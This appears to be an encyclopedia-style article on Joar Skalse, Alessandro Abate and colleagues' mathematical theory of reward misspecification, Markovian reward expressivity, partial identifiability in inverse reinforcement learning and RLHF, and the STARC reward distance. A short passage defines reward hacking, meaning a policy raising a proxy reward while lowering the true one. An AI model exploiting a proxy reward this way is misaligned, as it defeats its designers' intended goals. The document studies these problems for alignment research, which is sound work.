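# Joar Skalse and the Oxford Control and Verification Group on reward misspecification and partial identifiability

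## The research programme, and what a reward function can and cannot express

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods for working out what people want an artificial system to do. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the designer states the goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and the program looks for behaviour that produces a high total. Writing such a rule by hand is hard for complex goals, so researchers often infer it from human data, such as demonstrations or people's choices between two attempts at a task. The inferred rule can be wrong, and Joar Skalse, Alessandro Abate and a changing set of co-authors study mathematically when it can be trusted.

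Most of this work comes from the Oxford Control and Verification Group (OXCAV), which Abate leads in Oxford's Department of Computer Science. The group works more broadly on formal verification (proving that a system meets its specification) and optimal control, with applications from smart energy to biology. Skalse completed his doctorate at Oxford under Abate in 2025, and their joint paper on misspecification won an Outstanding Paper Award at AAAI-23, a large AI conference. According to King's College London's page *Joar Skalse*, he is now a postdoctoral research associate in technical AI safety there and previously ran Deducto, a startup he co-founded. Charlie Griffin, a co-author, is extending the group's reward theory in an Oxford doctorate that runs to 2027, according to *Reward Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* from UKRI, the British research funder.

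### The mathematical setting

The theory rests on the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of making one decision after another. An MDP has six parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function τ, a distribution μ₀ over starting states, a reward function R and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent (the decision-maker) is in some state s and takes an action a. The transition function gives the probability of each next state s′, and the agent receives the reward R(s, a, s′). This reward is "Markovian", meaning that it depends only on the current transition.

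An endless run of states and actions is a trajectory, written ξ. Its return is the discounted total

G(ξ) = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

so that with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 arriving two steps from now counts for 8.1. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and J(π) is the return it earns on average. Ranking all policies by J produces the policy ordering. Doubling every reward changes J but leaves the ordering alone, and for most purposes the ordering is what matters.

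Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function behind an observed policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns a policy. Inferring the reward function requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people's goals produce their actions.

### The agenda

Skalse laid out the programme in February 2025, as he was finishing his doctorate, in a series of posts that opens with *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*. He first asks what language people should use to give goals to AI systems. Markovian reward is the default, but it is not obviously the right choice. He then asks how similar the stated goal and the intended goal must be before it is safe to optimise the stated one, how to measure the difference between them, and what happens when that difference is too large. The remaining questions are about learning.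 He asks which methods find a good enough reward function given enough data, how badly they do when their assumptions about people are false, and how to optimise a reward function safely when one knows only a bound on its error.

Skalse works on reinforcement learning, even though large language models now learn mostly by imitating text, because he thinks reward optimisation is the only way of setting goals that is not inherently limited by what people already know how to do. In his example, a chess program that imitates strong human players might become slightly better than any of them by pooling their best play, but it needs something like reward maximisation combined with search to invent strategies that no human knows. He therefore expects that someone will eventually give an AI system a reward function and tell it to optimise that function in a large, open-ended domain. His theory is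 about this problem rather than any particular training algorithm, so it would still apply if the system pursued the reward by some other means.

He also thought that, with a bit more attention, the field could have a "mathematical theory of outer alignment" in one to three years, not counting any help from strong AI proof assistants. Outer alignment is the problem of specifying the right goal. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal its designers specified. Skalse says that the agenda does not help with inner alignment, and that this may be the bigger problem. When a commenter doubted that the agenda "tackles" outer alignment, Skalse replied that it could come close to solving it, because the theory will either establish how reward learning can do the job or explain why it can't. A proof of impossibility would therefore also count as success, which makes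 the timetable somewhat less ambitious than it sounds.

### What counts as expressing a task

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, first presented at the 2023 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, had already examined what Markovian reward functions can express. The answer depends heavily on what it means to express a task. If it means only that the desired policy is optimal, most of the difficulty disappears, because any deterministic policy can be made optimal with a reward of 0 for the action it takes in each state and −1 for any other. A few goals are still a problem. No Markovian reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the *only* optimal policy, because whenever that mixture is optimal, so is playing rock every time.

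Skalse and Abate set a stricter requirement, that the reward function put all policies in the intended order, including bad ones. They argue that training seldom finds the best policy in a complicated environment, such as a robot's, so the ranking of the imperfect policies it might produce matters a good deal. A critic can fairly say that misordering two terrible policies does no harm. This objection bears on the impossibility results that follow, which all concern the full ranking.

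### Several objectives at once

Suppose a task has k reward functions R₁, …, Rₖ, and a rule that ranks policies by combining their scores J₁, …, Jₖ on these functions. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markovian reward reproduces that ranking, then so does a weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ. No single Markovian reward can express a rule whose ranking differs from that of every weighted sum.

A small example with a single decision shows why. Action a scores 1 on the first objective and 0 on the second, while action b scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. A policy that picks a with probability p has expected scores J₁ = p and J₂ = 1 − p. The rule that Skalse and Abate call MaxMin ranks policies by the worse of these two scores. Always choosing a gets 0, as does always choosing b, but a 50/50 mix gets ½ and so ranks above both.

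Suppose a single reward function assigns x to a and y to b. An equal mix of the two has an average reward of (x + y)/2. This is greater than x only if y > x, and greater than y only if x > y, so no choice of x and y makes the mix better than both a and b.

The general proof uses the same fact. A policy's occupancy measure is a vector recording how often the policy makes each transition, with later occurrences discounted. J is the dot product of this vector with the list of rewards, so it is linear in the vector. If the combined ranking depends only on J₁, …, Jₖ, two policies with equal scores on every objective must also earn the same under the single reward function. The occupancy vectors of all policies fill an open region of the space they lie in, so this dependence extends to the whole space. A linear function whose value is determined by k other linear functions must be a weighted sum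 of them.

Many rules that people might want fail this test. One example is a lexicographic rule that puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties. Even a huge weight on safety cannot reproduce this rule, because two policies can differ so little in safety that a gain in speed outweighs the difference. Setting the weight on speed to zero leaves ties unbroken. Maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another also fails, as does counting how many thresholds a policy meets. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as MaxMin when the same objective is always the worst, which reduces to a single reward function.

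It is less clear how much this matters in practice. A reward function fails to express the lexicographic order only when it has to rank randomised policies as well as deterministic ones. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in safety between them, and a large enough weight on safety reproduces the lexicographic order. To choose that weight, the designer would have to know something about the attainable scores in advance, a difficulty that Skalse and Abate raise for approximations of this sort.

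Their theorem has a forerunner in economics. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if a group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, the group's utility must be a linear combination of the members' utilities. He assumed finitely many outcomes and preferences over every lottery on them. An MDP can have infinitely many trajectories, and its policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them, so the version for MDPs needed its own proof.

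### Risk, and what might have happened

Someone may prefer a policy that always earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, even though the second averages 5.5. Economists model this caution by applying a concave function to the payoff, so that each additional unit adds less value than the last. With a square root, the first policy is worth √5 ≈ 2.24 and the second ½ × √11 ≈ 1.66. In reinforcement learning, the payoff is the return G of a whole trajectory, so a natural way to model the same caution is to look for a second reward function whose return is √G.

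At least at ordinary discount rates, no Markovian reward function can express risk aversion about the return from another. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ ≥ 0.5 and two reward functions rank all trajectories alike, then their returns satisfy G₁ = b·G₂ + a for some constants a and b > 0. The returns can therefore differ only by shifting and rescaling, which rules out the exponential, logarithmic and quadratic utilities that economists use. The intuition is that a cautious agent's willingness to gamble depends on how much reward it has already collected, and a Markovian reward takes no account of the past.

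The condition γ ≥ 0.5 comes from the proof. In trajectories built from only two transitions, repeated in any order, the discounted weight on one of them is a sum of powers of γ, and when γ ≥ 0.5 such sums reach every value between zero and the maximum. The trajectories therefore fill an unbroken line, and two return functions that rank trajectories the same way along all such lines can differ only by a shift and a rescaling. Skalse and Abate were unsure whether the theorem needs this condition, but it does need some lower limit on γ. For example, if γ = 0.1 and three transitions are worth 0, 1 and 3 under one reward function and 0, 1 and 2.5 under another, the first step at which two trajectories differ outweighs everything after it. Both functions then rank trajectories alike, but their returns differ by more than a shift and a rescaling. This matters little in practice, since practitioners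 typically set γ to 0.9 or more.

A more interesting loophole is that the theorem covers all conceivable trajectories, including ones that cannot occur in a given environment. In a tree-shaped environment, only one path leads to each state, so the state determines the path taken and a designer can build any transformation into the reward function. But the designer needs to know the environment in detail, and the resulting reward function would not induce the same behaviour in other environments.

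The same trade-off applies to what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which concern what an agent *could* do. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which requires the agent only to keep that option open. They model such a task as a reward R◇(s, a, τ) that takes the transition function τ as an input. In any one environment, some ordinary reward function gives the same policy ordering as R◇, but no single ordinary reward function does so in every environment unless R◇'s dependence on τ is trivial.

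This result is close to a restatement of the definitions, and Skalse and Abate call the proof straightforward. Their argument that the single-environment version is not good enough matters more. To write that version, a designer would have to list by hand every state from which the start is reachable, but much of the point of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for environments that nobody has mapped. They also argue that modal instructions can be safer. If the real world is more dangerous than the simulation, an agent that learnt in simulation to avoid *risky* states will probably cope better than one that learnt to avoid only *unsafe* ones.

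These limits do not rule out using machine learning for such tasks. Algorithms already exist for lexicographic, constrained and risk-sensitive objectives. For modal tasks, Skalse and Abate sketch a method but do not implement it. The agent learns its main task while also learning how well it could do at side tasks, such as getting back to the start, and its reward depends on those estimates.

### Seventeen ways to state a goal

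In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 formalisms, including Markovian reward. Skalse is one of the six authors, but Abate is not. They call formalism X at least as expressive as formalism Y if, in every finite environment, X can produce every policy ordering that Y can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

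No practical formalism can express every ordering of policies that the others can. For example, discounted Markovian reward, long-run average reward per step, and linear temporal logic can each express an ordering that neither of the other two can. Linear temporal logic scores a policy by the probability that its trajectory satisfies a given logical formula.

- Discounted reward always changes smoothly as the policy changes. It cannot capture "press the button only finitely often", because a policy that presses with a one-in-a-million chance at each step will almost surely press for ever, while a policy that never presses succeeds completely.
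- Long-run averages ignore any difference that appears only early on.
- A temporal-logic formula is either true or false of a trajectory, so it cannot put three deterministic policies in strict order when the environment is deterministic too.

Reward machines add a finite memory of the past to Markovian reward. They can express everything that Markovian reward can, but they share its smoothness, so they cannot express some of what the other two can.

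Among the more expressive formalisms, it matters whether a non-linear function is applied before or after averaging over trajectories. Applying it to each trajectory's return before averaging gives exactly the policy orderings that arbitrary scores for whole trajectories can give. Applying it after averaging can express "make this outcome at least 50% likely, and don't care beyond that", which no scoring of individual trajectories can. Some lexicographic orderings of policies cannot be represented by any real-valued score.

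Subramani and colleagues did not measure how hard the formalisms are to optimise, but they suspect that none of the most expressive ones is tractable in general. Some of their equivalence results also depend on unrealistic constructions. One requires a function that can recover an entire trajectory from a single real number, which no computer with finite precision can do. Another lets a multi-objective task use as many reward functions as there are transitions, which is 400 in an environment with ten states and four actions. The comparison covers only policies that ignore history, and the ordering changes when history-dependent policies are included. Rankings of occupancy measures are near the top of the original ordering, but reward machines can distinguish history-dependent policies that these rankings cannot.

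### Does rationality guarantee a reward function?

A well-known theorem seems to make all this beside the point. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between lotteries obey certain axioms ranks them by the expected value of a utility function, a single number for each outcome. The axioms require that the preferences

1. rank every pair of lotteries, without cycles;
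2. are continuous, so that if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mix of L and N beats M and some other mix loses to it;
3. are independent, so that mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison does not change the verdict.

If a reward function is just a utility function, any goal it cannot express must break an axiom, and may not be a sensible goal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out that the theorem also has a practical advantage, because it separates the specification of reward from the mechanics of the environment.

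Skalse replies that the theorem makes assumptions that do not hold in reinforcement learning. He and Abate mention some of these, such as a finite set of outcomes and preferences over every possible lottery. More importantly, the theorem allows the utility to be *any* function of the outcome. In an MDP the outcome is a whole trajectory, and the axioms do not require its utility to be a discounted sum of rewards for separate steps. Michael Bowling and colleagues likewise conclude in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) that the axioms yield a reward that may depend on the entire history, and that a Markovian reward requires a further axiom. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh found in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) that even memoryless preferences give only a reward for each transition together with a multiplier on the future return. The usual cumulative sum requires a stronger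 condition.

The reply works better for some of the tasks than for others. It fails for risk aversion, because an agent that maximises the expected value of √G obeys every axiom, yet no Markovian reward expresses its objective. MaxMin does violate independence, since it ranks a and b equally but ranks their mix above both. Lexicographic preferences violate continuity. Subramani and colleagues concede that when only finitely many trajectories are possible, any ranking of trajectory lotteries that no scoring of trajectories can produce must violate one of these two axioms, and they question whether there is much to gain from going beyond such scorings. A defender of MaxMin can question independence itself, since someone with one indivisible gift and two equally deserving people may well prefer tossing a coin to simply picking one of them. The dispute largely does not apply to modal tasks, because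 they concern how rewards should vary between environments and the theorem takes the outcomes as given.

An argument from the axioms also supports Skalse's position. In *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations*, Pitis and colleagues add two conditions to von Neumann and Morgenstern's: Pareto indifference (options that are equal on every objective are equal overall) and dynamic consistency (roughly, that later preferences do not overturn earlier plans). They derive an impossibility result from these conditions and conclude that rational agents with several objectives need non-Markovian rewards. For example, if two objectives count equally today but one is discounted by a factor of 0.5 per step and the other by 0.9, their weights will be about 1 to 357 after ten steps. The right trade-off therefore depends on how much time has passed, which a Markovian reward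 leaves out.

Most reward learning methods fit a Markovian reward function to their data, so if no such function can express the person's goal, the model is wrong from the start. Skalse and Abate leave open how much one could lose by approximating such a goal with a Markovian reward. Skalse still thinks reward functions are probably a very reasonable choice of language for goals. His later theorems, which cover what data can reveal, the distance between reward functions, and false models of behaviour, assume that a Markovian reward function for the person's goal exists.

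## Why data leaves the reward function partly undetermined

Even when a Markovian reward function describes a person's goal exactly, watching that person may not be enough to identify that function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced IRL as a formal problem in 2000, pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every policy is then optimal. They worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal when the reward depends only on the current state, and suggested picking the one that best separates the demonstrator's policy from other policies. The reward function chosen this way is not guaranteed to be the true one.

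*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes the whole set of reward functions that remain possible given the data, instead of adding assumptions until only one is left. It treats a data source as a function f that turns the true reward function R* into data. For demonstrations, f(R*) is the demonstrator's policy, and for comparisons, it is the probability of each answer. With unlimited data, a learner determines f(R*) exactly and settles on some R′ for which f(R′) = f(R*), but it cannot tell from the data which such R′ is the true reward function.

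The intended use of a reward function can also be written as a function, g. If the goal is to compute an optimal policy, g maps each reward function to its set of optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues write f ≤ g if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). In that case, every reward function that fits the data gives the same result for that use, so the ambiguity is harmless.

The same relation orders data sources. If f ≤ g but not g ≤ f, then f gives strictly more information about the reward function. Some sources are incomparable because each determines something about the reward function that the other leaves open. If g can be computed from f, then g is at least as ambiguous as f. Many results follow from this once one knows what the Q-function leaves undetermined about the reward function. The optimal Q-function, Q*(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and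 acting optimally afterwards.

### Potential shaping and S′-redistribution

Two ways of changing a reward function account for most of the ambiguity. Potential shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, gives each state s a number Φ(s) and sets

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose γ = 0.9, and Φ is 10 at one state and 0 everywhere else. Entering that state from elsewhere now adds 9 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 10. The subtraction comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 9 at the moment of entry, and the two cancel. Over a whole trajectory, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent's choices don't affect this term, so the policy ordering stays the same. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case.

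S′-redistribution is any change that preserves the average reward of each action in each state:

E[R₁(s, a, s′)] = E[R₂(s, a, s′)],

where the average is over next states s′ drawn from τ(s, a). If an action leads to either of two states with probability 0.5, rewards of 1 and 1 are equivalent to rewards of 3 and −1, since both pairs average 1. Rewards for impossible transitions can take any value.

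### What demonstrations reveal

Most IRL algorithms use one of three behavioural models. In the simplest, the demonstrator is optimal and takes only actions with the highest Q*. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ*(s, a)).

The parameter β controls how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. If two actions differ by 1 in Q*, the demonstrator picks the better one 73% of the time when β = 1 and more than 99% of the time when β = 5.

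A maximal causal entropy (MCE) demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus, with weight α, for the randomness of its own choices. Its policy has the same exponential form as a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's, with β = 1/α, but replaces Q* with a "soft" Q-function that includes future bonuses. It therefore assigns extra value to reaching a state with several good options, whereas a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator evaluates each action as if all its later choices will be optimal.

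Although they are different, the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models leave exactly the same things undetermined. Skalse and colleagues prove that either policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. For the Boltzmann-rational policy, the logarithm of the ratio between two action probabilities is

log[π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = β[Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b)].

The policy thus determines how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good the state is overall. Potential shaping lowers every Q-value in a state by Φ(s), which preserves the differences between them, and S′-redistribution doesn't change the Q-values at all.

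With ten states and four actions, a reward function consists of 400 numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. A policy has only three free probabilities per state, or 30 in total, which leaves 370 dimensions of the reward function undetermined.

But for many purposes these 370 dimensions don't matter. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank policies the same way exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. This again follows because a policy's score J is linear in its occupancy measure. Two linear functions rank all the points of an open region alike only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Potential shaping and S′-redistribution together make up all the changes that add the same constant to every policy's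 score. A learner with unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational or MCE demonstrator can therefore rank every policy correctly, if its model of the demonstrator is right and the environment stays the same.

An optimal demonstrator reveals less. From its policy, one can infer only that some function Ψ satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is one of the optimal actions. In other words, one may give each state any value Ψ(s) and then choose any rewards under which the optimal actions achieve that value and all others fall short. For example, if three actions in a single decision are worth 3, 2 and 0, the optimal policy is the same as if they were worth 3, 0 and 2. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that optimal policies are never enough to guarantee the correct policy ordering,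 except in an environment with one state and two actions. This matters if training is likely to end at an imperfect policy.

Even this result assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time, so any action it never takes must be worse. Without this assumption, Ng and Russell's zero reward is again a candidate. Skalse and colleagues accept that the assumption may be demanding, but think that getting it wrong does little harm if the aim is to find an optimal policy. The learner may wrongly reject some good actions, but it will not mistake a bad action for an optimal one.

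A noisy demonstrator reveals more about the reward function than a perfect one if the amount of noise depends on the stakes. A demonstrator who took a random action 5% of the time, whatever the stakes, would reveal no more than an optimal one.

Some of these results are closely related to other work. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, had already characterised the ambiguity for MCE policies when the reward depends only on the state and action. Economists study much the same problem when they infer preferences from a series of choices, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits a version of the result to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite sets of states and actions. Skalse and colleagues added the Boltzmann-rational model and rewards that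 depend on the next state, and they were the first to characterise the ambiguity of comparisons between trajectories.

### What comparisons reveal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, learns a reward function from people's choices between pairs of outputs. The usual model is again Boltzmann noise. If a person compares two stretches of behaviour ζ₁ and ζ₂, with returns G(ζ₁) and G(ζ₂), the probability of choosing ζ₂ is

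exp(βG(ζ₂)) / [exp(βG(ζ₁)) + exp(βG(ζ₂))].

If people can compare stretches of any length, this data source determines the reward of every possible transition. The proof compares a single transition with an empty stretch, which has a return of zero. If people choose the transition over the empty stretch with probability p, its reward must be (1/β) log[p/(1 − p)]. With β = 1, a transition that people choose 73% of the time has a reward of about 1, and one they choose 88% of the time has a reward of about 2.

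Nobody is likely to ask people whether they would prefer a single transition or no transition at all. If people compare only whole trajectories from the starting states, the data are also compatible with any potential shaping in which Φ is the same at every starting state, and with any rewards for transitions that the agent can never reach. This extra ambiguity doesn't affect the policy ordering.

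In language models, the prompt corresponds to the starting state, and people usually compare two responses to the same prompt. The reward then has a separate unknown offset for each prompt, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out. These offsets don't affect the choice of response, because the model never chooses between prompts. They matter more when someone compares scores across prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that data comparing poems only with other poems do not show how a poem ranks against another kind of text.

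Now suppose that people compare outcomes without error. From the starting state, a safe action earns 1, while a gamble earns either r or 0 with equal probability, and then the task ends. People will rank r above 1 and 1 above 0 whether r is 3 or 1.5. But the gamble is worth 1.5 on average if r = 3 and only 0.75 if r = 1.5, so the ranking doesn't determine which action is best. With Boltzmann noise and β = 1, people would choose r over 1 about 88% of the time if r = 3 and 62% if r = 1.5, so the frequency of their choices would distinguish the two values.

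The environment affects how much people's error-free comparisons reveal about the reward function. Skalse and colleagues show that in some environments, these comparisons determine the reward function up to a positive multiple, because people can compare one large reward with several small ones. In other environments, the comparisons determine only the ranking of the rewards and whether each is positive, negative or zero. The earlier theorem about risk aversion implies that this ambiguity would largely disappear if people compared all conceivable trajectories, including impossible ones, with a discount rate of at least 0.5.

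The advantage of noisy comparisons depends on unlimited data. With β = 1, a 99% preference means a difference in return of 4.6, and a 99.9% preference means a difference of 6.9. Someone who gives the same answer 100 times out of 100 could easily have either preference, and real datasets seldom repeat a question that often.

It also depends on people making exactly the assumed kind of mistake. If they gave the wrong answer 10% of the time regardless of the stakes, the frequencies would reveal only the ranking. A learner that assumed Boltzmann noise would interpret any single comparison as a reward difference of 2.2, however large the real difference was. Smaller departures from the model can also bring ambiguity back. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a model in which judgements of some responses are more variable than judgements of others, by unknown amounts.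 Multiplying all the rewards and spreads by the same factor then leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Fixing the scale requires information other than comparisons, such as the probability that each response exceeds each of two fixed quality thresholds.

Another difficulty is that RLHF datasets usually pool many people's answers. Suppose three people rank responses A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No single reward function can reproduce these majority preferences. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that giving the reward model a more detailed representation of responses can make this problem worse, because it exposes more comparisons that no single score can rank consistently. In such cases, there is no true reward function to identify.

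### Using the reward in another environment

So far, the learner has learnt and used the reward function in the same environment. But one reason to learn a reward function, rather than copy the demonstrator's policy, is to use it in a different environment, such as the real world after learning in a simulation.

In the earlier example, an action led to either of two states with probability 0.5, and no demonstration could distinguish rewards of (1, 1) from rewards of (3, −1). Suppose the probability of the first state falls to 0.1 in the new environment. The average reward is still 1 for (1, 1), but it is now 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6 for (3, −1). If the alternative is to do nothing and earn 0, taking the action is now better under (1, 1) and doing nothing is better under (3, −1).

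The error can be arbitrarily large. For example, rewards of 127.25 and −125.25 still average 1 in the old environment, but they average −100 in the new one. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward function and any set of target averages, some reward function matches the true averages in the old environment and produces the target averages in the new one for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. For each such state and action, the rewards must satisfy two linear equations, one for the old average and one for the new. These equations have a solution because two different probability distributions are always linearly independent.

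Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid on which the agent can slip. In the training environment, an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. A reward of 1 for each of these three outcomes gives the same expected reward as −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. If the floor stops being slippery, the agent always moves straight, and the second reward function penalises it for going right. One can choose the other rewards so that the two functions give every action the same expected reward on the slippery floor but disagree completely about left and right when the floor isn't slippery.

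They prove that if the transition function differs at all, even in a single state, some candidate reward function will have the wrong optimal policies. This is a worst-case result, and a small change does serious damage only if the rewards are extreme or the choice was already close. If the probability in the first example falls only to 0.49, the average of (3, −1) falls only to 0.96. For the average to fall to −100, the rewards would have to be 5,051 and −5,049. A learner that favours moderate rewards would not choose these, but the theorem gives no reason to trust such a learner unless the true rewards are moderate too.

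The same thing happens with the discount rate. In the example of potential shaping, the agent earned an extra 9 for entering a state and lost 10 on leaving it. At γ = 0.8 the loss counts as only 8, so passing through the state brings a net gain of 1, and a larger Φ would make the gain larger. All three behavioural models are vulnerable to both problems, and the same theorems are also relevant when a learner assumes the wrong discount rate or transition function. These results assume that the demonstrator discounts by a constant factor. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, find that IRL cannot adequately characterise the preferences of people who discount in other ways.

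Boltzmann-noisy comparisons do better here because they involve particular outcomes rather than averages, so they can distinguish (1, 1) from (3, −1). The reward function they determine will still work when the transition probabilities change, provided that the noise model is exactly right and the new environment has no transitions that the old one lacked.

### Reducing the ambiguity

A simple remedy is to assume that the reward depends only on the state and action. There is then no next-state reward to redistribute, so rewards like (3, −1) are no longer candidates. But Skalse and Abate point out that a combination of the two transformations survives, in which potential shaping uses the average of Φ over next states:

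R₂(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

This average still depends on the environment. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an action leads with probability 0.5 to a state where Φ is 10. The action gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which balances the later loss. If the probability drops to 0.1, the expected loss is only 0.9, so the action looks better than it should by 3.6. The assumption may also be false. One can always rewrite a next-state reward as a state-action reward by adding extra states to the model, but this requires data about those states.

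Observing the same person in several environments removes more of the ambiguity. For an MCE demonstrator and state-action rewards, Cao and colleagues show that the candidates all have the form

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where v, the value of each state, can be anything. A second environment gives a second equation for the same R, with its own policy and its own v. With ten states and four actions, setting the two expressions equal gives 40 equations in 20 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, this determines the reward up to a constant. Two different discount rates also work.

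Rewards that depend on the next state take more data to determine. Each environment supplies only the average reward for each action, so determining the rewards for ten possible next states takes at least ten different distributions over those states. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers proved in 2022 that linearly independent transition matrices guarantee transfer even when the reward is not fully determined.

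The choice of environments matters as well as their number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two grids with different layouts, where a reward learnt in the first works in both but a reward learnt in the second may not. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents algorithms that choose the environments, with guarantees on how many demonstrations they need. These methods require a demonstrator who can act in environments the researcher chooses, which is easier to arrange in simulation than in real life.

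Combining different kinds of data can also help. Skalse and colleagues prove that two incomparable sources are always more informative together than either is alone. For example, Q-values leave S′-redistribution open, and the returns of whole trajectories leave some potential shaping open. Each source settles what the other leaves open, so together they leave open only the rewards for transitions that never occur. But most of the sources they studied have similar ambiguities, so combining them within a single environment may not add much. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines data from several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far they fall short of optimal. Each demonstrator's data rules out some reward functions, and the remaining set can be informative even if no demonstrator is close to optimal.

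Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that the framework is hard to apply because, outside simple cases, it is difficult to check whether all the candidates are equivalent. They also object that it gives only a yes-or-no answer. A data source fails the test if two candidates differ at all in the intended use, even if choosing the wrong one would do almost no harm.

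Their alternative is to calculate the largest loss each decision could incur under any candidate, and to choose the decision for which this loss is smallest. For example, if one candidate puts the advantage of one policy over another at 1, and the only other candidate puts it at −0.6, the safest estimate is 0.2, which cannot be wrong by more than 0.8. A designer can use this worst-case error to decide whether to collect more data. So far, their algorithm only estimates how much better one policy is than another. They also assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and do not depend on the next state, which excludes the unlimited errors that Skalse and colleagues found in new environments.

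## Measuring how far apart two reward functions are

A reward function learnt from real data will rarely rank every policy exactly as the true one does, so researchers need a way to tell small errors from large ones. The ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the two lists of rewards fails at this even in an environment with one state and two actions. The rewards (1, 0) and (100, 0) are 99 apart but rank all policies alike, because both favour the first action. The rewards (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) are only 0.02 apart but rank policies in opposite orders.

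In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward "unhackable" if no change of policy can raise its expected return while lowering that of the true reward. They prove that, when randomised policies are allowed, this holds only if the two reward functions rank policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same expected return. Nearly every imperfect reward function can therefore lead to some loss, so a yes-or-no test of whether one is safe to optimise would not help much. It is more useful to know how large the loss can be.

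### Building the STARC distance

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of distances whose name is short for "standardised reward comparison". Computing one takes three steps.

1. Remove potential shaping and S′-redistribution, the two changes that leave the policy ordering alone. A linear rule c, called a canonicalisation function, replaces each reward function R with a standard representative c(R). Two reward functions get the same representative exactly when they differ only by these two changes.
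2. Divide c(R) by its size, so that multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant makes no difference. If c(R) is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

Each step allows some choice. The first step can use the equivalent reward function with the smallest Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squared rewards). In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use this version to study wrong behavioural models, and halve the final distance so that it lies between 0 and 1.

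In the environment with one state, potential shaping can only add the same constant to both rewards, and S′-redistribution does nothing because there is only one next state. The smallest equivalent of (1, 0) is therefore (0.5, −0.5). Its norm is about 0.71, and dividing by it gives (0.71, −0.71). The rewards (100, 0) become (50, −50) and then (0.71, −0.71) as well, so their distance from (1, 0) is 0. The other pair becomes (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). These are 2 apart, and halving that gives a distance of 1, the maximum.

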